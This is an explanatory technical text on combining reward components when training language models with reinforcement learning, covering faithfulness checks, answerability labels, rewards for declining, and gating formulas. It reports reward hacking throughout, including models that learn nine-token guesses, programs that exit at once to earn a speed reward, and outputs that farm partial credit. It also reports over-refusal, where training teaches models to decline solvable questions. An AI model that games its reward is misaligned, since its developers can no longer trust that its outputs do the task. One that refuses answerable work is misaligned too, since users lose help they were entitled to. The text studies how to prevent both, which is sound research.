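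The checklist score for the whole output is the geometric mean of its claims' scores, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. If three claims score 1 and one scores 0, the ordinary average is 0.75 but the geometric mean is 0. Good claims therefore can't make up for one that scores 0, but every extra claim also risks lowering the total. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, an output with one claim averages 0.9 and an output with five averages 0.59.

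In practice, the checklist had the opposite effect, probably because the gate rejects bundled claims. On the FELM dataset, the fine-tuned model produced 4.4 claims per response without the checklist and 5.2 with it. F1 rose from 66.1 to 67.2 on FELM and from 71.7 to 73.2 on a second dataset. But the original model, with only a prompt, had scored 68.6 on FELM. The lowest FELM scores, between 58.9 and 64.9, came from models trained on the verifier's verdict and format without fine-tuning first. These models made fewer, broader claims.

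*LazyMem* puts its gate directly on faithfulness. The model reads old conversation messages, decides which ones a question needs, and compresses those for a second model that answers. A judge scores each compressed message from 0 to 2 for faithfulness to the original and from 0 to 2 for usefulness:

quality = 0 if faithfulness is 0; otherwise (faithfulness + usefulness) / 4

A useful but made-up message scores 0, whereas a plain average would give it 0.5. A faithful but useless message still scores 0.5, but a separate reward for keeping the right messages discourages those. If the model keeps no messages, the quality score is 0. Yu and colleagues leave the quality score out of the reward until more than 99% of outputs are in a valid format, to avoid paying for a judge to evaluate invalid ones. They then give it half the total weight.

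Reinforcement learning raised answer accuracy from 73% to 85% on 100 test questions, and from 63% to 68% on a second benchmark the model had not trained on. Yu and colleagues did not train the model without the faithfulness term, so the improvement may have come from the other rewards. Of the 15 errors that remained on the first benchmark, 13 arose while the model was selecting and compressing messages. In one case it kept the amount of a buyer's mortgage pre-approval, $350,000, but dropped the sale price of $325,000, so the second model couldn't calculate the difference. The judge scores each kept message separately, so every message can be rated faithful even when the set leaves out something the answer needs.

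## Rewarding the choice to answer or decline

Output E declines to answer, so a faithfulness check has nothing to examine and the answerability check is needed to score it. E scores 0 on that check, regardless of its scores on other components, and B, C and D score 1. Comparing the flag with its gold label takes one line of code. Getting the label right is harder, and so is choosing rewards that don't teach the model to answer everything or decline everything.

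### What makes a question answerable

The label describes a question together with the material supplied for it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the material sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, and the material may even support a false one, but it must settle the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille shows that the country is France.

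If the lease file lacked both P2 and P5, a model might still give the correct notice period of 60 days, by luck or from memory of similar leases, but it should decline to answer. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) applies this rule by giving models five irrelevant documents and counting any answer as a failure, even a correct one. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the material was insufficient. A reward for the answer alone would reinforce all of those outputs.

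A label can instead describe whether the model can answer a question from memory. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 responses to each training question, marked the question "out of knowledge" if none was right, and used this label in some of their training variants. The label suits a model that answers from memory but is wrong for the lease record, because a model can fail 256 times on an answerable question by misreading the passages.

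### Making unanswerable examples

The obvious method is to take an answerable question and remove its gold passages. This is easy to get wrong:

| Passages supplied | Correct output |
|---|---|
| All six | 60 days |
| All but P5 | 30 days, since nothing now amends P2 |
| All but P2 | 60 days, since P5 still gives the new period |
| All but P2 and P5 | decline |
| All but P2 and P5, plus the landlord's letter P7 | 60 days |

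If a program removed one gold passage and set the flag to false, the label would be wrong here whichever passage it removed. Removing both makes the label correct only if no other passage, such as P7, gives the same information.

Another method pairs the question with documents that don't answer it. Random documents make this too easy, because the model can learn to decline whenever the text is off topic. *NOVA* (2026) lists harder kinds, which match the question's entities, relation or theme but lack the needed evidence. For the lease, these might be a letter to the same tenant about parking, a clause on the notice a landlord must give before entering, and a general guide to ending leases. The answerable examples need distractors too. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) adds irrelevant passages to sufficient evidence, so that the model can't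 treat irrelevant text as a sign to decline.

A language model can also rewrite answerable questions into unanswerable ones. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had models do this to competition mathematics problems, for example by deleting a condition. Two of the researchers checked 300 samples by hand and judged 86.9% of o3-mini's rewrites and 66.8% of GPT-4o's correct. Many of GPT-4o's failed rewrites were still answerable, so training on them would have taught a model to refuse problems it could solve.

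Whichever method produces the examples, the labels need an independent check. On 115 deliberately hard cases, Joren and colleagues' best labeller, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example, agreed with human labels 93% of the time. The figure was 83% for an entailment model given the gold answer and 81% for a search for the gold answer in the text. Such a search can match the right words in the wrong place, such as "60 days" in a deposit clause.

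Labels of "answerable" can also be wrong. The same labeller judged the material insufficient for 55.4% of a sample from the answerable part of MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions. Even if the labeller makes more mistakes on these questions than on the test cases, that share is too large to dismiss as the labeller's error. Training on questions with insufficient material as if they were answerable would reward the model for filling gaps from memory.

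### When declining pays

Let u be the chance that the question is unanswerable, given what the model can see. Let p be the chance that its answer would be right if the question is answerable, and b the payment for rightly declining. A right answer pays 1, and everything else pays 0. The expected rewards are then:

answering: (1 − u) × p

declining: u × b

The model does better to decline when u × b exceeds (1 − u) × p, which happens when u is greater than p / (p + b). If every wrong answer costs c, including any answer to an unanswerable question, the expected reward for answering becomes (1 − u) × p − c × [1 − (1 − u) × p]. With p = 0.6, some possible rules give these thresholds:

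| Reward rule | Declining pays when u exceeds |
|---|---|
| b = 1 | 0.375 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.545 |
| b = 1, and a wrong answer costs 0.5 | 0.21 |
| b = 1, and declining an answerable question costs 0.5 | 0.52 |

The threshold also depends on the model's skill. If p is 0.2 and b is 1, declining earns more reward on average once u exceeds 0.17, so the reward favors declining hard questions even when they are probably answerable. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals* warns of this bias, since the model is rewarded for declining if that decision is right, but is rewarded for answering only if both the decision and the answer are right. In *Veri-R1*, the evidence exemption for "not enough info" added to the advantage of declining.

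*Abstain-R1* (2026) makes declining harder to exploit. On an unanswerable question, it gives a reward of 0.3 for declining and adds 0.7 if a verifier model accepts the output's explanation of what is missing, such as "the file has no notice clause". A model that explains correctly half the time earns an average of 0.65 for declining, and using that as b gives a threshold of 0.48. For a model that declines without explaining, the threshold is 0.67. *Abstain-R1* also penalizes refusing a solvable problem, which raises both thresholds.

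Other rules give a fixed reward for declining, whether or not the question was answerable. Wei and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so declining has the higher expected reward when the overall chance of being right is below one half. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives the same reward for declining as for a right answer. A model that always declined would get the maximum reward, yet the trained Qwen3-8B declined only 55.2% of questions on one benchmark and 27.5% on another. The paper attributes this to training finding a high reward without changing the model's behaviour much. The thresholds therefore show which behaviour a reward favours, but training may stop well short of the optimum.

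*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) controls how often the model declines by adjusting a fixed reward for declining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) starts with a reward equal to 1 minus the model's estimated success rate on each question. It then lowers the reward if the current batch contains too many refusals and raises it if there are too few.

It helps to work out the reward for every case by hand before training, because a formula can reward the wrong behavior. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trains a model to check a claim by asking and answering smaller questions about a document. One component of the reward multiplies three scores for each question: whether it can be answered from the document, whether it asks about one thing, and whether the model's answer is correct. If the model answers "I don't know", the formula drops the third score. That answer therefore earns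 nothing when the question can't be answered from the document and can earn full marks when it can. Under this component alone, "I don't know" is the safest reply to any answerable question, although the component was meant to reward good questions and other components reward informative answers.

### The share of unanswerable training questions

A model that can't tell answerable from unanswerable questions can still learn how common each kind is, so its u is the share of unanswerable questions in training. With p = 0.6 and b = 1, it earns more reward by answering everything if that share is 30% and by declining everything if it is 50%.

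A model that can partly distinguish them combines the share with whatever evidence it finds in the passages. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a question is unanswerable are the odds implied by the share, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is on an unanswerable question than on an answerable one. Declining pays when these odds exceed p / b, which is 0.6 here:

| Unanswerable share | How many times likelier the evidence must be |
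|---|---|
| 1% | 59 |
| 10% | 5.4 |
| 30% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.6 |

At 50%, the model should decline even when the evidence leans slightly towards the question being answerable.

Shi and colleagues tested these same shares, plus 0%, using PPO rather than GRPO and a reward with b = 1. With no unanswerable problems, training reduced refusals. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in one human-written set before training and 8% afterwards. Replacing 1% of the training problems with unanswerable ones made little difference, but replacing 10% made a large difference for three of the four models. Averaged over the unanswerable test sets, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from below 20% to about 80%, and it levelled off at about 95% with shares of 30% and 50%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate stayed near 15% until the share reached 30%, then rose to about 90%.

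Training models to refuse unanswerable problems lowered their accuracy on solvable ones. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems in training to 45% when they made up half the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 36% to 25%. Some of that loss may come from having fewer solvable problems to learn from, because the unanswerable ones replaced them. When 10% of the problems were unanswerable, most losses were under 5 points.

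Shi and colleagues also report that refusal carried over to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. After training with the 10% share, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of them. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have got the same result. Refusal rates are hard to interpret without the rate of wrong refusals on similar answerable questions.

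### Drifting to one extreme

A reward that treats declining as just another wrong answer pushes the model to guess. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with such a reward and with their three-level one. With retrieved documents, the results on two benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | same as a wrong answer | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
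| CRAG | between right and wrong | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| MuSiQue | same as a wrong answer | 26.1% | 73.7% | 0.2% |
| MuSiQue | between right and wrong | 15.0% | 15.9% | 69.1% |

On MuSiQue, the three-level reward removed 58 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 11 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the application. It probably is for the tenant, who would act on the answer.

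The opposite drift, toward refusing, starts in groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals, where the three-level reward gives every refusal a positive advantage. *KARL* (2026) found that, early in training, such groups dominated what the model learned about refusing, and calls the result an "abstention trap". Learning stops once every output in a group is a refusal.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the reference model, may not help. If the model answers with probability g, the reward's effect on that decision is proportional to g × (1 − g), which vanishes as g approaches zero. The penalty should pull g back up, but its effect shrinks by the same factor. If the model uses shared features to decide whether to answer easy and hard questions, wrong answers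 to hard ones can therefore lower the probability of answering easy ones, and nothing then restores it. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero as the penalties for wrong answers disappear, so the training curve seems to show improvement.

They confirmed this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 500 questions that it answered correctly 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. In all three runs, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and didn't recover for at least 6,000. The models answered from memory, and the researchers built the training mix so that answering every question would lose points on average, a condition that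 many datasets won't meet.

Raising the penalty for wrong answers may not have the intended effect either. Once the model answers so rarely that a group of G outputs contains at most one answer, normalisation gives that answer an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, but in such groups the effective threshold is 50%.

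To fix this, Che and colleagues make the model answer every training question and report its confidence, and they reward both correctness and accurate confidence. A program then declines for the model when its confidence is too low. In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. For the lease record, this would mean adding a confidence field and letting a program set the answerable flag. But Che and colleagues used a small trained add-on to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so confidence that the model writes out might work less well.

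### Ground-GRPO

*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* trains answers, citations and refusals together, using a method called Ground-GRPO. A question counts as unanswerable if the supplied documents are insufficient. The reward has these parts:

- The tag score is the share of the four tags around the reasoning and the answer that appear exactly once.
- The format score is 1 if the whole layout is correct. Otherwise the output gets only its tag score.
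- Each statement that contains a gold answer earns 0.5.
- Such a statement earns another 0.5 if its citation is correct and loses 0.5 if it isn't.
- The refusal score depends on how closely the output matches a standard apology, on a scale from 0 to 1. Above 0.85 it counts as a refusal. Refusing an unanswerable question earns the similarity score, and attempting an answerable one earns 0.5.

Training has two stages. Stage 1 uses 300 answerable questions and every part except the refusal score. Stage 2 adds that score and uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. Both draw equally on three datasets: ASQA, QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, and ELI5, whose answers are explanations. The trainer samples eight outputs per question. For a correctly formatted output with one statement, the Stage 2 rewards beyond format are:

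| Output | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, good citation | 1.5 | not possible |
| Right answer, bad citation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | up to 1 |

On an answerable question, D's fault therefore lowers the reward by as much as B's. If q is the chance of a right and well-cited answer, and all other answers earn 0.5, declining earns more on average when u exceeds (0.5 + q) / (1.5 + q). This threshold is 0.5 when q is 0.5. Since half of the Stage 2 questions are unanswerable, a model that couldn't recognise them would earn more by answering everything if q were above 0.5, and by declining everything if q were below 0.5. Answers with several correct statements can earn more, which favours answering.

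The main measure, Trust-Score, is the average of three F1 scores for correct answers, citations and the choice to answer or refuse. Models trained with both stages beat those trained with Stage 2 alone in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. The average gain was 6.8% over Stage 2 alone and 12.5% over Stage 1 alone, and the score for refusals improved most, by 15.8%. The two-stage models also had more training than either alternative, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the order of the stages.

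The effect was clearest on ExpertQA, a dataset the models weren't trained on. Three models that reason before answering attempted 94% to 99% of its questions after Stage 1 alone, 81% to 98% after Stage 2 alone, and 45% to 69% after both. The published scores imply that only about 31% of the questions were answerable, so all three models still answered too often after both stages.

Across the three main datasets, Ground-GRPO raised Trust-Score by an average of 11.5 points for reasoning models and 7.0 for instruct models, which answer directly. The average for instruct models conceals some failures. Qwen3-4B Instruct got worse on ASQA, where its Trust-Score fell from 58.2 to 55.5 and its answer correctness from 62.5 to 51.3. LLaMA-3.1 Instruct had answered only 1% to 4% of questions before training, and afterwards it answered all of them:

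| Instruct model and training | ASQA answered | QAMPARI answered | ELI5 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (share answerable) | 64% | 30% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, Ground-GRPO | 99.6% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Ground-GRPO | 70.8% | 52.5% | 34.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, Ground-GRPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, imitation of GPT-4 | 72.2% | 33.7% | 21.1% |

Stage 1 may have caused the LLaMA failure, since it never rewards a refusal. If a model enters Stage 2 answering 98% of the time, about 15% of its groups of eight still contain a refusal that the reward can reinforce. But a model that always answers gets the same refusal score for all eight outputs to an unanswerable question, so it can't learn to decline. The imitation run in the last row avoided this by training on about 10,000 examples that included refusals. It had more than three times as much data, so the comparison doesn't show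 that imitation is generally better.

The citation penalty also affected refusals. Without it, Qwen3-8B's refusal score on QAMPARI fell from 68.0 to 22.8, the score a model gets for answering every question. Qwen3-4B's refusal score hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the penalty matters more for larger models, but Qwen3-4B answered nearly every question even with the penalty, so its score had little room to fall.

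Training also produced refusals that contradicted the model's own reasoning. In one case, the reasoning identified Josef Bican as the player with the most goals in world football, with 805, but the final output was an apology for not finding an answer. Adding a reward from an entailment model, which checked whether the reasoning supported the decision to answer or decline, improved agreement between the two by 8% but lowered Trust-Score by an average of 1.2%.

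### When no proof can certify "unknown"

Formal logic offers only a partial check on answerability, even though a program can verify a proof. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given a set of premises. Each output has a separate section with the case for each verdict. The "true" section may include a proof of the statement, and the "false" section a proof of its negation. The proof checker Lean can verify both. The "unknown" section has no proof, because a model that fails to prove either side may have missed a proof that exists.

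All three sections earn credit for agreeing with the gold label and with the final answer, but only the first two can earn credit for an accepted proof. The "unknown" training labels also lack a proof check. Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept a "true" or "false" example only if Lean accepted a proof of it, but kept an "unknown" example once Lean accepted the translation of its premises and statement. A stronger model had helped assign some of the "unknown" labels, so a few may belong to statements that a better prover could prove or disprove.

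On 1,700 test questions, Qwen3-8B scored 90.0% before training, 92.7% after ordinary GRPO and 93.7% when each section also received its own advantage. Swapping the advantages of the "true" and "false" sections reduced the score to 72.8%, so it matters which section gets which advantage. But ordinary GRPO reached 91.9% even with random rewards, so less than one point of its gain came from the content of the reward. The full system, which can repair failed proofs at test time, reached 96.5%. These overall accuracies don't show whether the model got better at recognising open questions.

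One way to certify "unknown" is to describe two situations that both satisfy the premises, one in which the statement is true and one in which it is false. *VeriLogic* doesn't use this test, but it also works for answerability labels. With P2 and P5 removed, a lease with a 30-day notice clause and one with a 60-day clause both fit the remaining four passages, so the question can't be answered from the file. If P2 is still there, the 60-day version contradicts it, and the correct label is "answerable".

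## Combining the components with sums, weights and gates

The simplest way to combine the five scores is to add them with equal weight. In the table below, the selection score is F1 against {P2, P5}. E gets a point for faithfulness only because it makes no claims that could lack support.

| Output | Schema | Selection | Faithfulness | Answerability | Answer | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
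| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.63 |
| B | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.67 | +0.56 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | +1.35 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.16 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.44 |

C has the highest sum, but training on the sum reinforces B, whose answer is wrong, more than three times as strongly as D, whose answer is right. B ranks above D because B's mistake loses it one point for the answer and a third of a point for the missing passage, while D's citations lose it all the points for selection and faithfulness.

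An output can also score well under the sum without answering the question. Suppose the model cites all six passages, quotes each one accurately and copies a sentence about parking as its answer. It earns 1 for schema validity, 0.5 for selection, 1 for answerability and, if the check tests only entailment, 1 for faithfulness. The total is 3.5, more than D gets, and the same routine would earn at least 3 points on any answerable question. Such credit is farmable, meaning a policy can collect it through a routine that doesn't do the task.

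### Default credit for empty outputs

The developer has to choose a default faithfulness score for outputs like E, and the choice affects when declining has a higher expected reward than attempting an answer. As before, let u be the chance that the question is unanswerable. Suppose attempts at answerable questions earn 4 points on average, attempts at unanswerable ones earn only the schema point, and a correct refusal earns full marks on the four components other than faithfulness.

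| Faithfulness score when there are no claims | E's sum | E's advantage | Declining pays when u exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 2 | −0.44 | 0.33 |
| always 0 | 1 | −0.85 | 0.50 |
| same as the answerability score | 1 | −0.85 | 0.43 |

The first rule rewards every refusal, right or wrong. The second never gives a correct refusal the full score. The third is the most sensible, and it matches the rule for empty selections. Leaving the component out and averaging the rest is riskier, because dropping a score made "I don't know" the safest reply in *DECOMPOSERL*. The comparisons below keep E's default point so that its total stays at 2.

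### Gating on the answer

A gate pays for one component only when the output has satisfied another. The schema check already works as one, because no program can read the rest of A. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, propose a formula called Trust-Anchored Gating that puts a gate on the most important reward, the anchor:

reward = anchor × (1 + λ₁r₁ + … + λₙrₙ) / (1 + λ₁ + … + λₙ)

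The anchor is 0 or 1, the r terms are the other scores, and each λ is the weight on one of those scores. With the answer as the anchor and every λ equal to 1, the reward is 1 for C, (1 + 2)/5 = 0.6 for D, and 0 for A, B and E. The advantages are +1.65 for C, +0.68 for D, and −0.78 for each of A, B and E.

This fixes the order of B and D, and the parking routine gets no reward. But A, B and E all get the same reward, as they did under the end reward. In a group of only those three, every advantage would be zero, even though B needs just one more passage to reach the right answer.

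Partial credit is informative because an output can earn it without the right answer, but this also makes it exploitable. B's points for valid JSON, real quotes and one of the two gold passages reflect progress towards C, but the parking routine earns most of the same points without getting any closer. Better checks, such as testing whether the answer addresses the question, can reduce the overlap between the points each earns, but the developer still has to decide how much to reward progress that may not be real.

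### A model of multi-reward hacking

Li and colleagues study cases where the combined reward rises while performance on the main task falls. They compare the combined reward with a true reward, which represents what the developer wants and is not used in training. A combined reward exhibits multi-reward hacking if every policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than some policy with a lower combined reward. This is a property of the combination, so it can occur even when each component is sound.

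Their mathematical model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity. Both are 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions, one of which never earns anything. The other two have these outcomes:

| Action | Both rewards | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary-favouring | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Primary-favouring | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

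Here η measures how compatible the rewards are, and ρ is the chance of earning the primary reward when the output doesn't earn both. The auxiliary-favouring action always earns the auxiliary reward, but the primary-favouring action sometimes fails to earn the primary reward, just as an honest attempt at a hard problem sometimes fails.

Theorem 1 covers symmetric rules, which give the same total if the two rewards are swapped. The rule must also give a higher total for one success than for none, and an additional success must never lower the total. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average updates drive the probability of the auxiliary-favouring action to 1, whatever the starting policy. Under a plain sum, the auxiliary-favouring action's expected reward is higher by (1 − η)(1 − ρ).

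For example, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the primary-favouring action earns the primary reward 91% of the time and the auxiliary-favouring action earns it 10% of the time. Their expected sums are 1.01 and 1.10, respectively. In a simulation that started with probabilities of 45% for the primary-favouring action and 5% for the auxiliary-favouring action, the primary-favouring action became more likely at first, but the auxiliary-favouring action then overtook it and reached 99% after about 10,000 updates.

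If the developer's true reward weights the primary reward by w_P and the auxiliary reward by a smaller w_A, this outcome counts as hacking when ρ × w_P exceeds w_A. A second theorem shows that with the gate, and the primary reward as its anchor, the policy instead converges to the primary-favouring action for any positive λ, provided that η is below 1 and ρ is above 0.

### What happened in training

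Li and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems with two auxiliary rewards. One paid for responses under 200 tokens. The other paid for negative final answers, which imitates a flaw in a grader, since only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, where pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four responses is right:

| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: mean tokens | Negative answers: pass@4 | Negative answers: share |
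|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Gated on correctness | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

The untrained model probably scored low because the 512-token limit cut off many of its responses, so correctness-only training is the better baseline. With the sum, the model learned to write only a nine-token guess, but with the gate it kept most of its accuracy and wrote responses 44% shorter than the baseline's.

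With the gate, the chance that a single response was right still fell from 50.3% to 43.8%, and about 37% of responses were short and wrong, compared with about 8% after correctness-only training. The gate gives no reward for short wrong answers, but it gives twice as much for short right answers as for long ones. The model seems to have learned to answer briefly even on problems that needed more work. The exact value of λ had little effect. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, values from 0.25 to 4 gave accuracies between 25.4% and 28.2%.

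The same pattern appeared in programming. When the auxiliary reward favored programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, too fast for any correct solution, Qwen3-4B trained on the sum learned to write programs that exit immediately. Its pass@4 was 0.108, compared with 0.593 for correctness only and 0.585 with the gate. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on the sum with the negative-answer reward performed about as well as the correctness-only run for most of training, then collapsed to 4.4% accuracy.

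On Llama 3.1 8B with a brevity reward, the sum didn't collapse, because the model learned to reason within the 128-token limit. Accuracy was between 55% and 62% with the sum, 62.7% with the gate, and 76.6% with correctness-only training.

### Why small weights and the minimum rule fail

In a group with no right answer, normalisation magnifies even a small auxiliary reward, as it did the 0.1 for a runnable SQL query. A small auxiliary weight therefore keeps a wrong answer's reward low, but not necessarily its advantage. In the lease example, B's advantage in a group of A, B and E is +1.19 whether the answer has a weight of 1 or 100.

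Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight must be in their model when no output can earn both rewards. If ρ is 0.5, the auxiliary weight can be up to 52% of the primary weight when the policy starts out strongly favouring the primary action, but only 29% when it starts by favouring the auxiliary one. If ρ is 0.2, even a weight of 0.1% fails from either start. Since most training sets include some hard prompts, no single weight is safe for all of them. On Qwen3-1.7B with the negative-answer reward, every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to nearly 100% negative answers, although smaller weights delayed the collapse. A weight of 0.1 worked on Qwen3-4B with the same reward, so a weight that works on one model may not work on another.

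Penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point didn't help either. With a weak penalty, training with the summed reward still collapsed, and with a strong one, the model barely learned.

The minimum rule gives a reward only when an output earns both rewards, so auxiliary-only outputs get nothing. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this rule, which fails instead because it also gives nothing for a correct long solution. The model gets no reward for the skill it needs before it can write correct short solutions, so the easiest way to earn any reward is a lucky guess. For the lease record, the minimum of the five scores is 1 for C and 0 for everything else, which is the same sparse reward as requiring every field to be right. The gate avoids this by rewarding the right answer on its own, with 0.2 in the lease example and 0.5 when there is one auxiliary reward.

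### Choosing the anchor by policy drift

When a developer doesn't know which reward to trust, Li and colleagues train the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps and choose the reward that changes the model least as the anchor. They reason that the starting model almost never takes a shortcut such as answering −1 to everything, so learning one requires a large change.

The method measures the change with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages, over the trained model's responses, how much more likely each one is than it was under the starting model. The direction matters because the forward version averages over the starting model's responses, which almost never include the shortcut. In the mathematics runs, the auxiliary rewards moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far per token as correctness did, so the method chose correctness every time. On Qwen3-4B, the forward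 version would have chosen brevity instead.

For structured outputs, this method could easily choose the wrong anchor. If a model already writes valid JSON 99% of the time, training it on schema validity alone will hardly change it. The method could then make schema validity the anchor and reward the other components whenever the JSON parses, which is nearly the same as adding all the components together. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. A developer who knows what matters most should choose the anchor directly.

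### How far the premises apply

The model in Theorem 1 contains no action that reliably earns both rewards. The two main actions earn both with the same fixed probability, and the policy can't improve at either. In the lease task, C earns every reward, and a language model that learns to read amendments will produce it more often. If the theorem's model included an action like C, it would have the highest expected sum and the proof wouldn't apply. The theorem describes tasks where correct answers are hard to produce and the auxiliary reward is easy to earn without them. Schema validity and default faithfulness credit fit that description better than selection, because finding P5 helps the language model answer "60 days".

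The auxiliary rewards were also synthetic. Few developers would reward negative answers, and a fixed 200-token limit is harsher than most length penalties. In *GDEPO*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a theorem prover on an equal-weight sum of correctness, brevity and lack of repetition. Proofs on the MiniF2F benchmark became 18% shorter than with a correctness-only reward, while the pass rate fell only from 84.8% to 83.2%. The starting model already solved 84.6% of these problems, so sacrificing correctness would have increased its total reward less.

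Li and colleagues also assume a single primary reward and leave the case of several to future work. If the lease record is useless without the right citations, answer correctness is the wrong primary reward, because D still earns 0.6. The developer could require both the right answer and the gold evidence set before rewarding anything else, but the reward would be sparser. The validity weight in *Veri-R1* is a softer version of this requirement. Any primary reward must count a correct refusal as a success, or the model will earn nothing on unanswerable questions.

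### When extra components leave the best policy unchanged

Adding components doesn't change what the best policy does if one output can maximise all of them. Let M₁ to Mₙ be the highest possible scores on a prompt, and let the weights w₁ to wₙ be positive. No output can earn more than

w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + wₙMₙ

and an output earns that much only if it reaches every maximum. If the policy can produce such an output every time, doing so is optimal under both the end reward and the sum. In the lease example, C and D are equally good under the end reward, and the extra components rule out D without promoting any wrong answer to the top.

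The condition fails if components conflict, as they do when brevity is rewarded on a problem that needs a long solution. It also fails if a label is wrong, for example because the gold answer depends on a passage missing from the gold evidence set. The model's abilities matter too, because a model that can't tell which answer is right can't always produce C, and its best available policy may be to earn the points that are easiest to get.

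Li and colleagues' Qwen3-4B runs with the brevity reward show that the objective and the training process can fail separately. This table scores three of the trained policies under three combination rules:

| Policy | Sum | 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare guesses (trained on the sum) | 1.21 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Trained on correctness only | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Trained with the gate | 1.14 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

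Guessing has the highest sum of the three, so the objective was at fault in that run. But guessing scores lowest with the 0.9 weight, and the gated policy beats it under the minimum rule. Training on those two rewards still ended in nine-token guesses, even though better policies were reachable from the same starting model.

Training can settle on such a policy because it reinforces only what the model samples. If an output like C appears once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 will contain one. Outputs like B appear far more often, and the sum can give them a large positive advantage in groups without C. As outputs like B become more likely, the model may sample C even less.

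### Other ways to favour the answer

Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, weight the parts of the reward when training models on tasks that need several tool calls. An output can earn 1 point for format, 3 for matching the tools' schemas, 1 if every call runs and 5 for the right answer. An output with the wrong format earns nothing. Since the answer is worth as much as everything else together, no wrong answer can outscore a right one. They report that lower weights on the answer led to reward hacking, with models writing valid calls that ran but gave wrong answers.

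The partial credit made a large difference in this task. Rewarded only for format and the final answer, Qwen3-8B solved 94.4% of one-call problems but only 1.3% of two-call problems. With the full reward, it solved at least 90% at every length up to six calls. Adding both the schema points and the execution point raised overall accuracy from 66.2% to 98.6%, while the schema points alone raised it to 71.3% and the execution point alone lowered it to 63.6%. A wrong answer could still earn half the maximum reward, but much of that credit was for necessary steps, because a chain of calls has to run before it can produce the right answer.

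Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, apply a full gate to reasoning about images. Their reward is:

total = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × right answer + 0.75 × right answer × step match × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

The step match is the share of the output's reasoning steps whose results match a reference solution, and the consistency term checks whether the last step agrees with the final answer. A wrong answer earns at most 0.10. A right answer in the correct format earns 0.35 with no matching steps and about 1.21 with full marks. The gate therefore keeps the reward for wrong answers low, but the reward can still discourage variety, because a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference can lose more than two thirds of its reward.

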